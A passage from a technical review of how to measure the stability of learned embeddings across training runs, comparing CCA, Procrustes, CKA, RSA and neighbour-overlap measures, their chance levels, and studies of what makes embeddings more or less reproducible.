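A baseline can also use the raw inputs. For the news archive, the researcher could describe each article by its word frequencies, reduce these to 100 components and compare them with each embedding. If the components agree with run 1 as closely as run 2 does, the two runs may share little beyond word frequencies.

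A stricter version uses linear regression to remove from both embeddings everything that the word frequencies can predict, then applies CCA to the residuals. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* mentions a similar method by Cui and colleagues (2022) for other similarity measures. If the regression uses m input components, the residual columns lie in a space of only n − 1 − m dimensions, so the mean squared correlation expected by chance rises to q/(n − 1 − m).

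Removing agreement that comes from the inputs can also remove structure that an embedding should represent. For example, word frequencies reveal a lot about whether an article concerns sport or politics, and a good embedding can represent the same distinction. The right baseline therefore depends on the claim. Agreement that comes from the inputs can count if a researcher only needs articles to keep their relative positions after retraining. To claim that training produced a reproducible feature, the researcher has to show that the agreement exceeds what untrained networks or the raw inputs would give.

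### Items that are not interchangeable

Shuffling also assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that if the embeddings were unrelated, every way of matching their rows would be equally likely. The assumption fails when items are grouped or resemble their neighbours.

Sankaran's breast cancer data contain 656 patches, 16 from each of 41 patients. Suppose two embeddings of width 30 have nothing in common except that each gives similar vectors to patches from the same patient. If those vectors were identical, there would be only 41 distinct items. The mean squared correlation expected by chance would then be 30/40, or 0.75, and at least 20 of the 30 correlations would equal 1. Shuffling the 656 patches individually would give a chance level of 0.05. Real patches from one patient are not identical, so the correct level lies between 0.05 and 0.75.

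*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends restricted shuffles for grouped items. One option is to shuffle whole patients, matching the 16 patches from one patient with the 16 from another. This keeps the similarity within each patient and tests whether the embeddings are related at all. Another is to shuffle patches only within each patient. The shuffled scores then still include agreement about differences between patients, so this tests whether the embeddings also agree about differences within a patient. For the news archive, the groups could be whole stories.

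Neighbouring patches in a single large image do not form separate groups. Suppose 914 patches lie in a row, and each coordinate has a correlation of 0.9 between adjacent patches that fades steadily with distance. For estimating the correlation between two unrelated coordinates, these patches provide only as much information as about 96 independent ones. The mean squared correlation expected by chance for embeddings of width eight is therefore about 0.08, but shuffling patches individually would give 0.009. Shuffling long blocks of neighbouring patches would preserve most of the similarity between neighbours.

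The chance level is even harder to estimate for graphs. A graph neural network usually computes a node's vector partly from its neighbours' features, so linked nodes tend to have similar vectors. Under the statistical model that Jeong and Donnat use, nodes are exchangeable before the edges are drawn. But both of their trained models embed the same copy of the graph, and its edges make the two embeddings vary smoothly over the same groups of nodes. Shuffling the nodes removes this shared pattern from the comparison, so it can make the estimated chance level too low. Most of Cora's papers belong to one connected component, so there are no natural blocks of nodes to shuffle instead.

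A researcher can build a baseline from the graph by giving two untrained networks the same edges but different random node features. Their embeddings share only the smoothing along the edges, so their CCA score estimates how much agreement the graph alone produces. The networks need the same width and number of layers as the trained models, because each extra layer usually averages over a larger neighbourhood and makes the embeddings smoother.

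## Which differences count: CCA, Procrustes, CKA and neighbour measures

The third premise is that the differences a stability score ignores do not matter for the intended use. CCA ignores every invertible linear map, including stretches that change which articles are nearest neighbours.

### The case for ignoring linear differences

An embedding is often the input to a linear classifier, which scores each article with a weighted sum of its coordinates. If an invertible matrix A turns the embedding X into XA, the weights A⁻¹w on XA give the same scores as the weights w on X. Every linear classifier on one embedding therefore has an exact equivalent on the other.

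For many models, the training error is also the same for both embeddings. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that choose among labels with the formula

P(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x) is the embedding of the input x, g(y) is a vector for the label y, and the sum runs over all labels. Many image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 have this form. In a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens. Roeder and colleagues proved that if two such models give the same probabilities for every input, their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map. They call this property linear identifiability.

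The proof starts from the ratio of the probabilities of labels a and b, in which the denominators cancel. The logarithm of this ratio is (g(a) − g(b))·f(x), and it must be the same in both models. For embeddings of width p, suppose p pairs of labels have difference vectors g(a) − g(b) that are linearly independent in each model, and let these vectors be the columns of L₁ for the first model and L₂ for the second. Then L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x), and multiplying by the inverse of L₁ᵀ gives f₁ as a linear map of f₂.

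The proof requires at least p + 1 labels for a p-dimensional embedding. A language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens usually has enough. The ResNet-18 that Li and Ni trained on CIFAR-100 has 512 coordinates but only 100 classes, so its class probabilities constrain at most 99 directions of the embedding.

Roeder and colleagues also tested how close real training comes to this ideal. In a simulation with 18 classes and two coordinates, the mean canonical correlation between two networks rose to its maximum during training. For a self-supervised model of CIFAR-10 images, linear similarity increased with the amount of data and the number of hidden units. They also compared four GPT-2 models of different sizes on about 2,000 sentences. Measured with SVCCA, the models agreed more in the last layer, which the theorem covers, than in three earlier layers outside its scope.

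### Models that nearly agree can differ nonlinearly

Two models trained on different resamples never give exactly the same probabilities, so it matters whether the theorem still holds approximately. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can fail completely. The paper measures the difference between two models' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

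In Nielsen and colleagues' counterexample, every label has a vector of the same length, ρ. A second model swaps the positions of some labels and moves each input's embedding along with its label. As ρ grows, both models put nearly all the probability for a given input on the same label, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero. The embeddings do not change, and no linear map relates one model's embeddings to the other's. When ρ was raised from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

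Something similar happened when they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run and between the cars and the horses in the other. These embeddings had only two coordinates, which forces ten classes into a tight arrangement, so the example may exaggerate the problem for wider embeddings. In a separate simulation, networks with wider hidden layers learned more similar embeddings.

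A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, identifies a kind of closeness that does guarantee linear agreement. It compares the logits, which are the scores f(x)·g(y) that the model converts into probabilities. Let d² be the squared difference between two models' logits, summed over labels and averaged over inputs. Then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(pμ)

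where μ is the p-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one model's logits. With p = 100, μ = 0.5 and d² = 10, the mean canonical correlation must be at least 0.8. If one direction of the embedding hardly affects the logits, μ is close to zero and the guarantee is empty.

The 2026 study tested this by distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. Some students matched the teacher's probabilities by minimising the KL divergence, and others matched its logits. On a synthetic dataset, both kinds reached 99.9% accuracy, but their mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for the students that matched probabilities and 0.999 for those that matched logits. On CIFAR-100, the correlations were 0.52 and about 0.77. On a set of bird images, linear classifiers could recover attributes such as crest colour from the embeddings of the students that matched logits,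 but did little better than guessing among the 33 attributes when they used the other students' embeddings.

So CCA detects an important kind of difference that similar accuracy can hide. The remaining question for the third premise is whether CCA should also detect linear differences.

### Uses that depend on distances

Suppose run E learns the embedding (s1, s2) and run F learns (10·s1, s2), where s1 and s2 are independent signals with variance one. As before, s1 measures how much an article is about sport and s2 how local it is. Both canonical correlations between the runs are 1.

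A reader opens an article at (0, 0) and searches for the most similar one. In run E, one candidate is at (0.3, 0) and another at (0, 1), so the search returns the first. In run F, the first candidate is at (3, 0) and the second is still at a distance of 1, so the search returns the second. Distance-based clustering methods, such as k-means, can change their results for the same reason. Whitening the embedding before the search makes both runs return the same results, but it also amplifies low-variance directions that may contain only noise.

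Even a linear classifier can depend on scale, because most software adds a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression, for example, adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the average squared error. The penalty multiplies the part of the prediction that comes from a direction with variance v by v/(v + λ). Suppose the target is s1 + s2 and λ = 1. The prediction is then 0.5·s1 + 0.5·s2 in run E and 0.99·s1 + 0.5·s2 in run F. These predictions have a correlation of 0.95, compared with 1 without the penalty.

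Kornblith and colleagues object to ignoring linear maps because neural network training depends on scale. In a linear network, gradient descent learns first along the input directions with the highest variance. If training stops early or the network has more parameters than it needs, the solution depends on the scale of the inputs but not on their rotation. They also point out that distances between images are similar across independently trained networks, and that methods such as style transfer rely on those distances.

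A measure can also ignore too much. Mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, stays the same under any invertible map, including nonlinear ones. Kornblith and colleagues reject it for comparing networks, partly because all the layers of a fully invertible network would get the same score, even if they arrange the data very differently. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) argue in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that the family of predictors a measure uses to compare two embeddings is implicitly set by what the measure ignores.

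### Procrustes, CKA, representational similarity analysis and neighbour overlap

Four alternatives to CCA are sensitive to stretching of the embeddings. In the formulas below, X and Y are centred embeddings of the same n items, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm.

**Procrustes similarity.** Divide each embedding by its norm, then apply Procrustes alignment. The squared distance that remains is 2(1 − s), where

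s = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ · ‖Y‖)

The numerator is the nuclear norm of XᵀY, which is the sum of its singular values. If the embeddings have different widths, the researcher adds columns of zeros to the narrower one. The name "Procrustes" can also refer to other summaries. *ReSi* describes a variant that averages the cosine similarity between each item's two vectors after alignment.

**Linear CKA.** Centered kernel alignment starts from the matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, whose entries are the inner products between pairs of items. It multiplies matching entries, adds them up and divides by the norms of both matrices. An equivalent formula avoids the n × n matrices:

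CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)**, a method from neuroscience, computes the dissimilarity between every pair of items in each embedding, then correlates the two lists of dissimilarities.

**Mutual nearest neighbours.** For each item i, find its k nearest neighbours in each embedding, N_X(i) and N_Y(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

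overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

The CCA scores, Procrustes similarity and linear CKA all come from the singular values of a cross-covariance matrix. They differ in whether the researcher whitens the embeddings first and whether the score sums the singular values or their squares.

| | Sum of singular values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Whitened embeddings | Mean canonical correlation | Mean squared canonical correlation |
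| Embeddings not whitened | Procrustes similarity | Linear CKA |

For runs E and F, the cross-covariance matrix has singular values of 10 and 1. Procrustes similarity is (10 + 1)/(√2 · √101), or 0.77. Linear CKA is (100 + 1)/(√2 · √10,001), or 0.71.

RSA also gives 0.71 if the dissimilarity is the squared distance and both signals have the same distribution. Subtracting the row and column means from a matrix of squared distances leaves the centred inner products multiplied by −2, so RSA with that centring is equivalent to linear CKA.

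Many studies instead define dissimilarity as one minus the correlation between two items' coordinates. Rotations and reflections can change this measure, although it is sometimes described as unaffected by them. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a correlation of −0.5, but reversing the sign of the second coordinate, which is a reflection, changes it to 0.5.

Neighbour overlap between runs E and F is just under 0.4 with a large comparison set and ten neighbours per article. In run F, each article's neighbourhood is long in the s2 direction and narrow in the s1 direction, so it shares less than half of its area with the round neighbourhood in run E.

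| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | Runs E and F |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | shift, any invertible linear map | 1.00 |
| Procrustes similarity | shift, rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.77 |
| Linear CKA | shift, rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.71 |
| RSA with squared distances | shift, rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.71 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | any change that keeps each item's k nearest neighbours | 0.39 |

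### Which answer suits which use

For a linear classifier with no penalty, runs E and F should score 1. For a search page that shows ten similar articles, neighbour overlap with k = 10 is the most direct measure, because it gives the share of results that would remain after retraining. Procrustes similarity suits maps and clusters of articles. Its alignment also gives the distance between each article's two positions, so the researcher can see which articles moved.

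Linear CKA can be misleading when a use depends on fine distinctions. It squares the singular values, so the directions with the most variance dominate the score. Suppose run G learns (10·s1, s2) and run H learns (10·s1, e), where e is noise unrelated to s2. Linear CKA is 0.9999 and Procrustes similarity is 0.99, but most of an article's ten nearest neighbours would change between the runs, because thousands of articles have similar values of s1 and the second coordinate determines which of them are closest. The mean canonical correlation is 0.5, which reflects the disagreement but doesn't measure its effect on search.

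Neighbour overlap can also stay high when CCA falls. If one run represents articles by a normally distributed signal s and another by s³, the correlation between them is 0.77. Cubing keeps the articles in the same order and stretches or compresses the scale only gradually, so with many articles, nearly all of each article's nearest neighbours stay the same.

The overlap score depends on the size of the comparison set. With more articles and the same k, the nearest neighbours are closer together, so a smaller disturbance can reorder them. A score from 2,000 articles is therefore not comparable with one from 20,000, even for the same two models.

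A search system that uses cosine similarity needs a further check, because cosine similarity depends on where the origin is. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding 10 to every coordinate raises it to 0.995. Such a shift doesn't affect any of the measures in the table if they use ordinary distances. The researcher can make neighbour overlap sensitive to the shift by finding neighbours with the search system's cosine formula, without centring first.

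### How the measures relate to linear prediction

Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CCA and CKA both measure how well predictions from two embeddings agree, averaged over many possible tasks. In a random task, each article gets an independent random number with mean zero and variance one, and linear regression predicts these numbers from each embedding. The agreement between the two sets of predictions is their average inner product over these random targets, divided by the product of their typical lengths. If the embeddings have the same width and the regression has no penalty, this agreement equals the mean squared canonical correlation.

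A ridge penalty makes high-variance directions contribute more to the predictions. As the penalty grows, the agreement approaches linear CKA. For runs E and F, the agreement falls from 1 with no penalty to 0.95 at λ = 1 and 0.72 at λ = 100, towards a limit of 0.71. Kornblith and colleagues found a similar link through ridge-regularised CCA. When suitably normalised, it ranges from the mean squared canonical correlation to linear CKA, with linear regression in between.

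The choice between CCA and CKA therefore depends partly on how strongly later users will regularise their models. A researcher who knows the likely penalty can calculate the agreement for that penalty instead of choosing either extreme.

Harvey and Lipshutz also show that the Procrustes distance sets an upper limit on the distance between optimal linear predictions, so two embeddings that are close after rotation must support similar linear predictions. If the embeddings have a low participation ratio, the reverse is also true, and similar linear predictions mean that the embeddings are close after rotation. The participation ratio is roughly the number of directions that hold most of the variance. It equals the square of the summed variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. The ratio is 2 for run E and 1.02 for run F.

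### Tests against known structure

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues helped popularize CKA through the layer-matching test described earlier. On the ten-layer image classifier, where every CCA-based score did poorly, linear CKA matched 99.3% of the layers correctly and linear regression matched 45.4%. On the Transformers, CCA did reasonably well but did not detect a difference in scale between two types of sublayer.

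In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how well similarity measures distinguish families of models. They compared 35 vision models, all pretrained on the same images, and grouped them by architecture and by whether training used labels. For each measure, they computed d′, which is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by a pooled standard deviation. They also tested soft matching, which pairs individual coordinates without rotating the embeddings.

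| Measure | Layers matched, Kornblith and colleagues | Family separation (d′), Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | not tested | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | not tested | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | not tested | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 1.55 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 1.02 |

The measures that ignore more kinds of difference separated the families less well. Wu and colleagues suggest that models of different designs may contain similar linearly accessible information but arrange it differently. If so, a low d′ for CCA partly reflects a real similarity between the models.

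Chance agreement may also have contributed. Wu and colleagues list cross-validation for Procrustes, soft matching and linear regression, but not for the CCA-based scores. They left these scores out of a parallel test on brain scans because the scans had many more measurement points than images, which inflated them. Their PWCCA formula also uses the weights that make the score almost equal to the plain mean, as shown earlier.

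Neither test settles which measure is best for stability. Both tests favour measures that are sensitive to differences between layers or designs, but a stability study compares runs of one design to find out whether their differences affect the intended use. Of the measures that *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* compared on BERT, PWCCA best tracked a loss of classification accuracy, and CKA did much worse.

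Wu and colleagues also combined all the measures, using a method that strengthens similarities the measures agree on. The combined score reached a d′ of 12.42, but some of the increase may come from the method itself, which is designed to sharpen groups. A combined score also makes it harder to tell which kind of difference caused a low value.

### Chance levels of CKA and neighbour overlap

Shuffling one embedding's rows gives a chance level for these measures, as it does for CCA. For linear CKA, the average over all possible shuffles is exactly

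√(R_X · R_Y) / (n − 1)

where R_X and R_Y are the participation ratios of the two embeddings in the comparison set. If all directions have about the same variance, this is close to p/(n + p). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives the simpler approximation p/n.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that the chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), whatever the width. The table assumes equal widths, equal variances and k = 10.

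| Width | Items | Mean squared canonical correlation | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.010 |
| 512 | 2,000 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.005 |

Trained embeddings rarely have equal variances, which gives linear CKA a lower chance level than CCA. For an embedding with 512 coordinates, a participation ratio of 10 and 2,000 items, the chance level is 0.005 for linear CKA and 0.26 for the mean squared canonical correlation. Procrustes similarity adds up singular values without squaring them, so its chance level falls more slowly as the number of items grows. With equal variances and many more items than coordinates, that level is about 0.85√(p/n), or 0.19 for 100 coordinates and 2,000 items.

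*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that, after calibration, vision and language models still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. High neighbour overlap between two runs is therefore not enough to conclude that the distances are stable. A rule such as "treat articles closer than 0.5 as duplicates" may need a new threshold after every retraining, even when the neighbour lists hardly change.

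### Centered Kernel Distance

A finite comparison set also biases the estimates when two embeddings agree. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance. Corrections can reduce the bias but not eliminate it, and they often increase the variance.

They study a related distance that does have an unbiased estimator. The Centered Kernel Distance (CKD) uses the same item-by-item matrices as CKA, with each inner product divided by the width of the embedding. Write S(X, Y) for the average product of matching entries in the two centred matrices. Then

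CKD² = S(X, X) + S(Y, Y) − 2S(X, Y)

The obvious estimate of S includes each item's inner product with itself, which makes the estimate too high. The correction starts by setting the diagonals of the two matrices XXᵀ/p and YYᵀ/q to zero. Call the results K and H, and let 1 be a column of ones. The corrected estimate of S(X, Y) is

[tr(KH) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀH1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀKH1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

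This version is unbiased when the items are a sample but the researcher has every coordinate of both embeddings, as in a stability study. In brain recordings the neurons are a sample too, so Xiong and colleagues add a second correction that leaves out the pairing of each neuron with itself.

For that harder case, they prove a limit on the variance of the estimate. Let ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y, where M is the number of items and N_X and N_Y are the numbers of sampled neurons. The variance is at most a constant times

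CKD² · ε + ε²

The rate does not depend on the dimension of the inputs, so complexity alone does not make images require a much larger sample. When the two systems are nearly identical, the first term almost disappears, and the bound on the standard error shrinks in proportion to ε instead of √ε. Tests on random networks, trained image networks and recordings from two monkeys agreed with the theory. Because the smaller of the two samples, neurons or images, dominates the error, Xiong and colleagues recommend recording about as many neurons as images.

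CKD depends on the overall scale of the embeddings, which is a practical drawback in a stability study. CKD² is about 2,450 between runs E and F, but about 4,900 between run E and a copy of itself with every coordinate multiplied by ten, even though the copy has exactly the same neighbours, clusters and maps. Dividing each centred matrix by its norm removes the dependence on scale and turns CKD² into 2(1 − CKA), but it also makes the estimate biased.

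The other drawback affects the most stable embeddings. Xiong and colleagues recommend estimating the variance with the bootstrap, but warn that the bootstrap is unreliable when CKD is close to zero, as expected when two runs almost agree.

### Differences between individual coordinates

CCA, Procrustes, CKA and distance-based neighbour measures all ignore rotations, so they cannot show whether individual coordinates keep their meaning. This limitation matters to someone who labels coordinate 12 "sport" or deletes coordinates to make a model smaller, but it does not matter for search.

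Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, showed how large such a hidden difference can be. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits using two methods, with 20 seeds for each. One method added a term to the training error that pushed each hidden unit to specialise in a single digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%, and CKA with the ordinary networks was 0.976 for both groups. RSA and Procrustes did not differ significantly either, but a measure of how the units are organised fell from 0.96 to 0.50.

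The specialised networks were also slightly worse at recognising heavily blurred digits, with 28% accuracy compared with 32%. The similarity scores did not reflect this difference. A comparison set of ordinary images can only test agreement on ordinary images, so a researcher who expects unusual inputs should include some.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that the choice of measure matters less when networks solve hard tasks. They prove that if two networks agree up to a linear map and a shift in two adjacent layers, many of their individual units must also match. A function such as ReLU puts a kink in each unit's response, and a linear map cannot remove the kink or move it to another unit. The guaranteed share of matching units is m/w, where m is the smallest number of nonlinear units the task requires in that layer and w is the number the layer has.

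For a layer with 512 units and a task that requires 50, the theorem guarantees a match for only about 10% of the units. The guarantee is strong only for networks with few spare units. In the GPT-2 comparison described earlier, 5.7% of neurons had a close match in other runs, which suggests that ordinary language models may have far more units than they need. Until someone measures m for real tasks, a researcher who needs stable coordinates should test them directly. One way is to find the best one-to-one matching of coordinates on half of the comparison set, then correlate the matched pairs on the other half.

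## What makes learned embeddings more or less stable

A low stability score can result from too little data, too much noise in the data, or a training method that gives different results from different random starts. Researchers have tested all three causes, but seldom in the same experiment and often without CCA.

### Three learners on simulated tissue

In 2021, Sankaran generated 10,000 colour images from known parameters so that learned features could be checked against the true ones. Each image is 64 pixels square and imitates a slide of tumour tissue with three types of cell. Random parameters set the number of cells (between 50 and 1,000), the size and frequency of each type, and how the cells cluster and mix. Each image also has a response value that represents the patient's prognosis. The response is a weighted sum of the parameters with no added noise, so the parameters determine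 it exactly.

The three learners were the same kinds as in Sankaran's 2022 simulation, described earlier. The supervised network, which was trained to predict the response, gave 512 values per image from its last hidden layer. The variational autoencoder, which did not use the response, gave 64. The random-features model needed no training and gave 1,048, each of which was the average strength of the image's match to one random patch.

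For each learner, Sankaran reserved 15%, 50% or 90% of the images for learning features, drew 20 bootstrap samples from that portion and fitted a model to each sample, giving 180 models in total.

To measure stability, Sankaran reduced the embeddings to fewer dimensions and aligned the 20 versions with generalised Procrustes analysis, which rotates all of them towards a shared average M. If Z_b is the aligned embedding from copy b and B is the number of copies, the score is

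(1/B) Σ ‖Z_b − M‖²

Sankaran calls this subspace stability, although smaller values mean a more stable embedding.

The comparison between learners relies on plots of the first two aligned dimensions. Each image appears as a star that links its 20 positions, so smaller stars mean more stable features. The supervised network had the largest stars, the random features had the smallest, and the autoencoder was in between. Features learned from 15% of the images were highly unstable and had little association with the response, while larger portions gave more stable features. A bootstrap copy of 15% of the images contains at most about 950 different images, compared with about 5,700 for 90%.

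One plausible reason for the ranking is that the supervised network's training error depends on only one weighted sum of its 512 features, which leaves other combinations of them free to vary between runs. The random-features model draws new patches in every run, but with 1,048 of them, much of the random variation should average out. The embeddings also had different widths, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of supervision.

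Sankaran also used CCA to measure how well the learned features matched the true parameters. The amount of training data made little difference to these canonical correlations, except that the supervised network's second correlation was noticeably lower when it learned from 15% of the images. For the other two learners, the features from 1,500 images were unstable in position but had about the same linear relationship to the true parameters as those from 9,000. Both results can hold because CCA ignores stretches and other linear differences that Procrustes alignment leaves in place. A CCA score between runs might therefore have shown a smaller effect of training data than the stars did, but Sankaran did not compute one.

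Using more images for learning leaves fewer for evaluation. When Sankaran applied stability selection, the regression picked the most features when half the images were used for learning. With 90% used for learning, the features may have been better, but the remaining 1,000 images gave the regression less power to detect them.

In the simulation, the regression selected the supervised features more often than the autoencoder's. This difference largely disappeared on the breast cancer images, so a ranking of learners from one dataset may not hold on another.

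### When more data lowers agreement

Three portions are too few to show how stability changes between them, and stability does not always rise with more data. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, found that agreement between two networks can fall and then recover as their training sets grow.

Their simplest case has an exact solution. Each training target is a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise. Two identical networks with one linear hidden layer learn from separate datasets of n samples that follow the same rule. With α = n/d, the correlation between their hidden layers is

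ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α is above 1

ρ = α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α is below 1

Networks that start from small weights learn a hidden layer that places all the items along a single line. Two such one-dimensional embeddings have only one canonical correlation, so the formula also predicts the CCA score. The table shows its predictions for networks with 200 inputs.

| Training samples | Correlation, SNR = 1 | Correlation, SNR = 5 |
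|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 220 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The agreement vanishes at 200 samples. This is the interpolation threshold, where the network can just fit every training sample exactly. Along each direction of the inputs, the network learns the true weight plus an error equal to the noise divided by √λ, where λ measures how much the training inputs vary in that direction. Near the threshold, some values of λ are close to zero, so the error becomes very large. Because the two datasets have different noise, the networks end up with unrelated weights. With far fewer samples, the errors are smaller, but each network learns only about the directions its samples cover. The factor α in the second formula accounts for this limited coverage.

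The derivation assumes that both sets of training inputs vary along the same directions. Umar and Laio checked the result in simulations with 200 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10,000 test items. The averages over 50 experiments matched the theory.

They then replaced the linear hidden layer with 20 ReLU units, which gave the network about 4,000 weights. Agreement was now lowest at about 4,000 training samples and no longer fell to zero. It was higher with less noise, both above and below the threshold.

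Umar and Laio trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate sets of 100 to 25,000 real images from CIFAR-10. Both networks in a pair had the same starting weights, so different starting points could not explain the disagreement. They added noise by replacing a share of the labels with random ones. Networks with cleaner labels agreed more, and agreement was again lowest near the interpolation threshold. A simpler network trained on handwritten digits gave similar results.

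These experiments used independent datasets, but bootstrap resampling can move a network to the threshold by reducing the number of distinct training samples. For example, two linear networks with 200 inputs and an SNR of 5, each trained on a new dataset of 316 samples, would correlate at 0.74. A bootstrap copy of the 316 samples contains only about 200 distinct ones, which puts the network at the threshold and could make a fairly stable method look very unstable. Repeating the study with several training set sizes would show whether the score is in a dip near the threshold.

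Agreement did not always follow accuracy. When the linear network had more samples than inputs, its test error was the same at every SNR, while agreement rose with the SNR. The constant test error is partly due to how error was measured. If the noise has a fixed variance σ², the expected squared error is σ²α/(α − 1), which does not depend on signal strength. But as a share of the target's variance, the error falls as the SNR rises.

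### Why Umar and Laio compared ranks

Umar and Laio measured agreement between two embeddings with a score they call conditional copula entropy. For every item, they found its nearest neighbour in one embedding and recorded that neighbour's rank by distance in the other. If the embeddings are unrelated, these ranks spread evenly over all possible values and the score is zero. The score rises as the ranks concentrate on particular values, such as the lowest ones.

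They give several reasons for avoiding SVCCA and CKA. Both measures look for linear correspondences, but the embeddings in a trained network can lie on strongly curved surfaces. CKA can also report false similarity when there are many features relative to the number of items, and measuring only some of a network's neurons distorts both scores. Another advantage of ranks is that the score can differ by direction, because one embedding may predict neighbours in another better than the reverse. Finally, they could calculate the score exactly for the linear network, where it equals

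−½ ln(1 − ρ²) − ½ρ²

A correlation of 0.83 gives a score of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.5 gives only 0.02, so moderate agreement looks almost like no agreement. A plot of this score therefore shows a wider dip around the threshold than a plot of correlations would.

Rotation and uniform scaling don't affect the score, but stretching an axis does. The results for the ReLU and image networks therefore show how well neighbours agree between runs, but not whether a CCA score would fall as far near the threshold.

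### Small text collections

Historians and social scientists often study collections they cannot enlarge, such as the opinions of one court. In 2018, Antoniak and Mimno measured how much word embeddings vary in such cases. For each of six collections, they trained 50 models for each combination of the four algorithms and three settings described earlier. They chose 20 query words per collection and calculated the standard deviation of each word's cosine similarities across the 50 models.

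The GloVe and latent semantic analysis algorithms gave the most consistent similarities when every model was trained on the same documents. PPMI, which factorises a table of word associations, varied most in every setting, but bootstrapping increased its variation less than that of the other algorithms. PPMI randomly drops occurrences of frequent words before training, which has an effect similar to resampling the text.

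In opinions from a US federal appeals court, for example, no word was among the ten closest to "pregnancy" in all seven bootstrap runs shown. One run's list included "viability", "fetus" and "abortion", while another's included "surgery", "incarceration" and "visit". A researcher with only one of these models could draw quite different conclusions about how the judges write about pregnancy, depending on which model it was.

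Cutting a collection to 20% of its documents increased the variation further. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging the similarities over several bootstrap models, and found that about 20 were enough. This requires no alignment, because rotating an embedding does not change its cosine similarities. Bootstrapping takes much more computation than training a single set of vectors, orders of magnitude more according to *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025), which proposes a statistical model of the uncertainty instead.

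Not all later studies resample the text. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) tested word embeddings from historical newspapers by running the algorithm five times on the same text. It compared each word's 20 nearest neighbours across runs using Jaccard similarity, the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across the two lists. The paper repeated the test for embeddings with 100 and 300 dimensions and for two minimum word frequencies. Because the text was not resampled, the test measures only the instability caused by the algorithm's random choices.

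### Learning methods and random starts

In *Compressing gene expression data using multiple latent space dimensionalities*, Way, Zietz and colleagues (2020) made one of the largest early comparisons of learning methods. They used three datasets that record the activity of thousands of genes in healthy tissue, adult cancers and childhood cancers. For each dataset, they trained five methods at 28 widths from 2 to 200, with five seeds each, on both the real data and data with each gene's values shuffled across samples. They trained 4,200 models in total.

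They compared runs with different seeds by applying SVCCA to the models' weight matrices, which have one row per gene. The score therefore measures whether two runs gave the genes the same roles. The stability scores in earlier sections instead compare the positions of items such as articles or patients.

On the adult cancer data, the linear methods principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA) and non-negative matrix factorisation were highly stable at every width. Variational autoencoders were mostly stable but became less so at larger widths. Denoising autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct data from a corrupted copy, were unstable, particularly at small widths. The childhood cancer dataset showed similar patterns, even though it has only about 700 samples, compared with about 11,000 for adult cancers.

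All the seeds used the same training data, and PCA has a fixed solution for any given dataset, so its high score is not evidence of stability under resampling. ICA also scores high because, as Way and colleagues note, it rotates the PCA solution, and rotation barely affects SVCCA.

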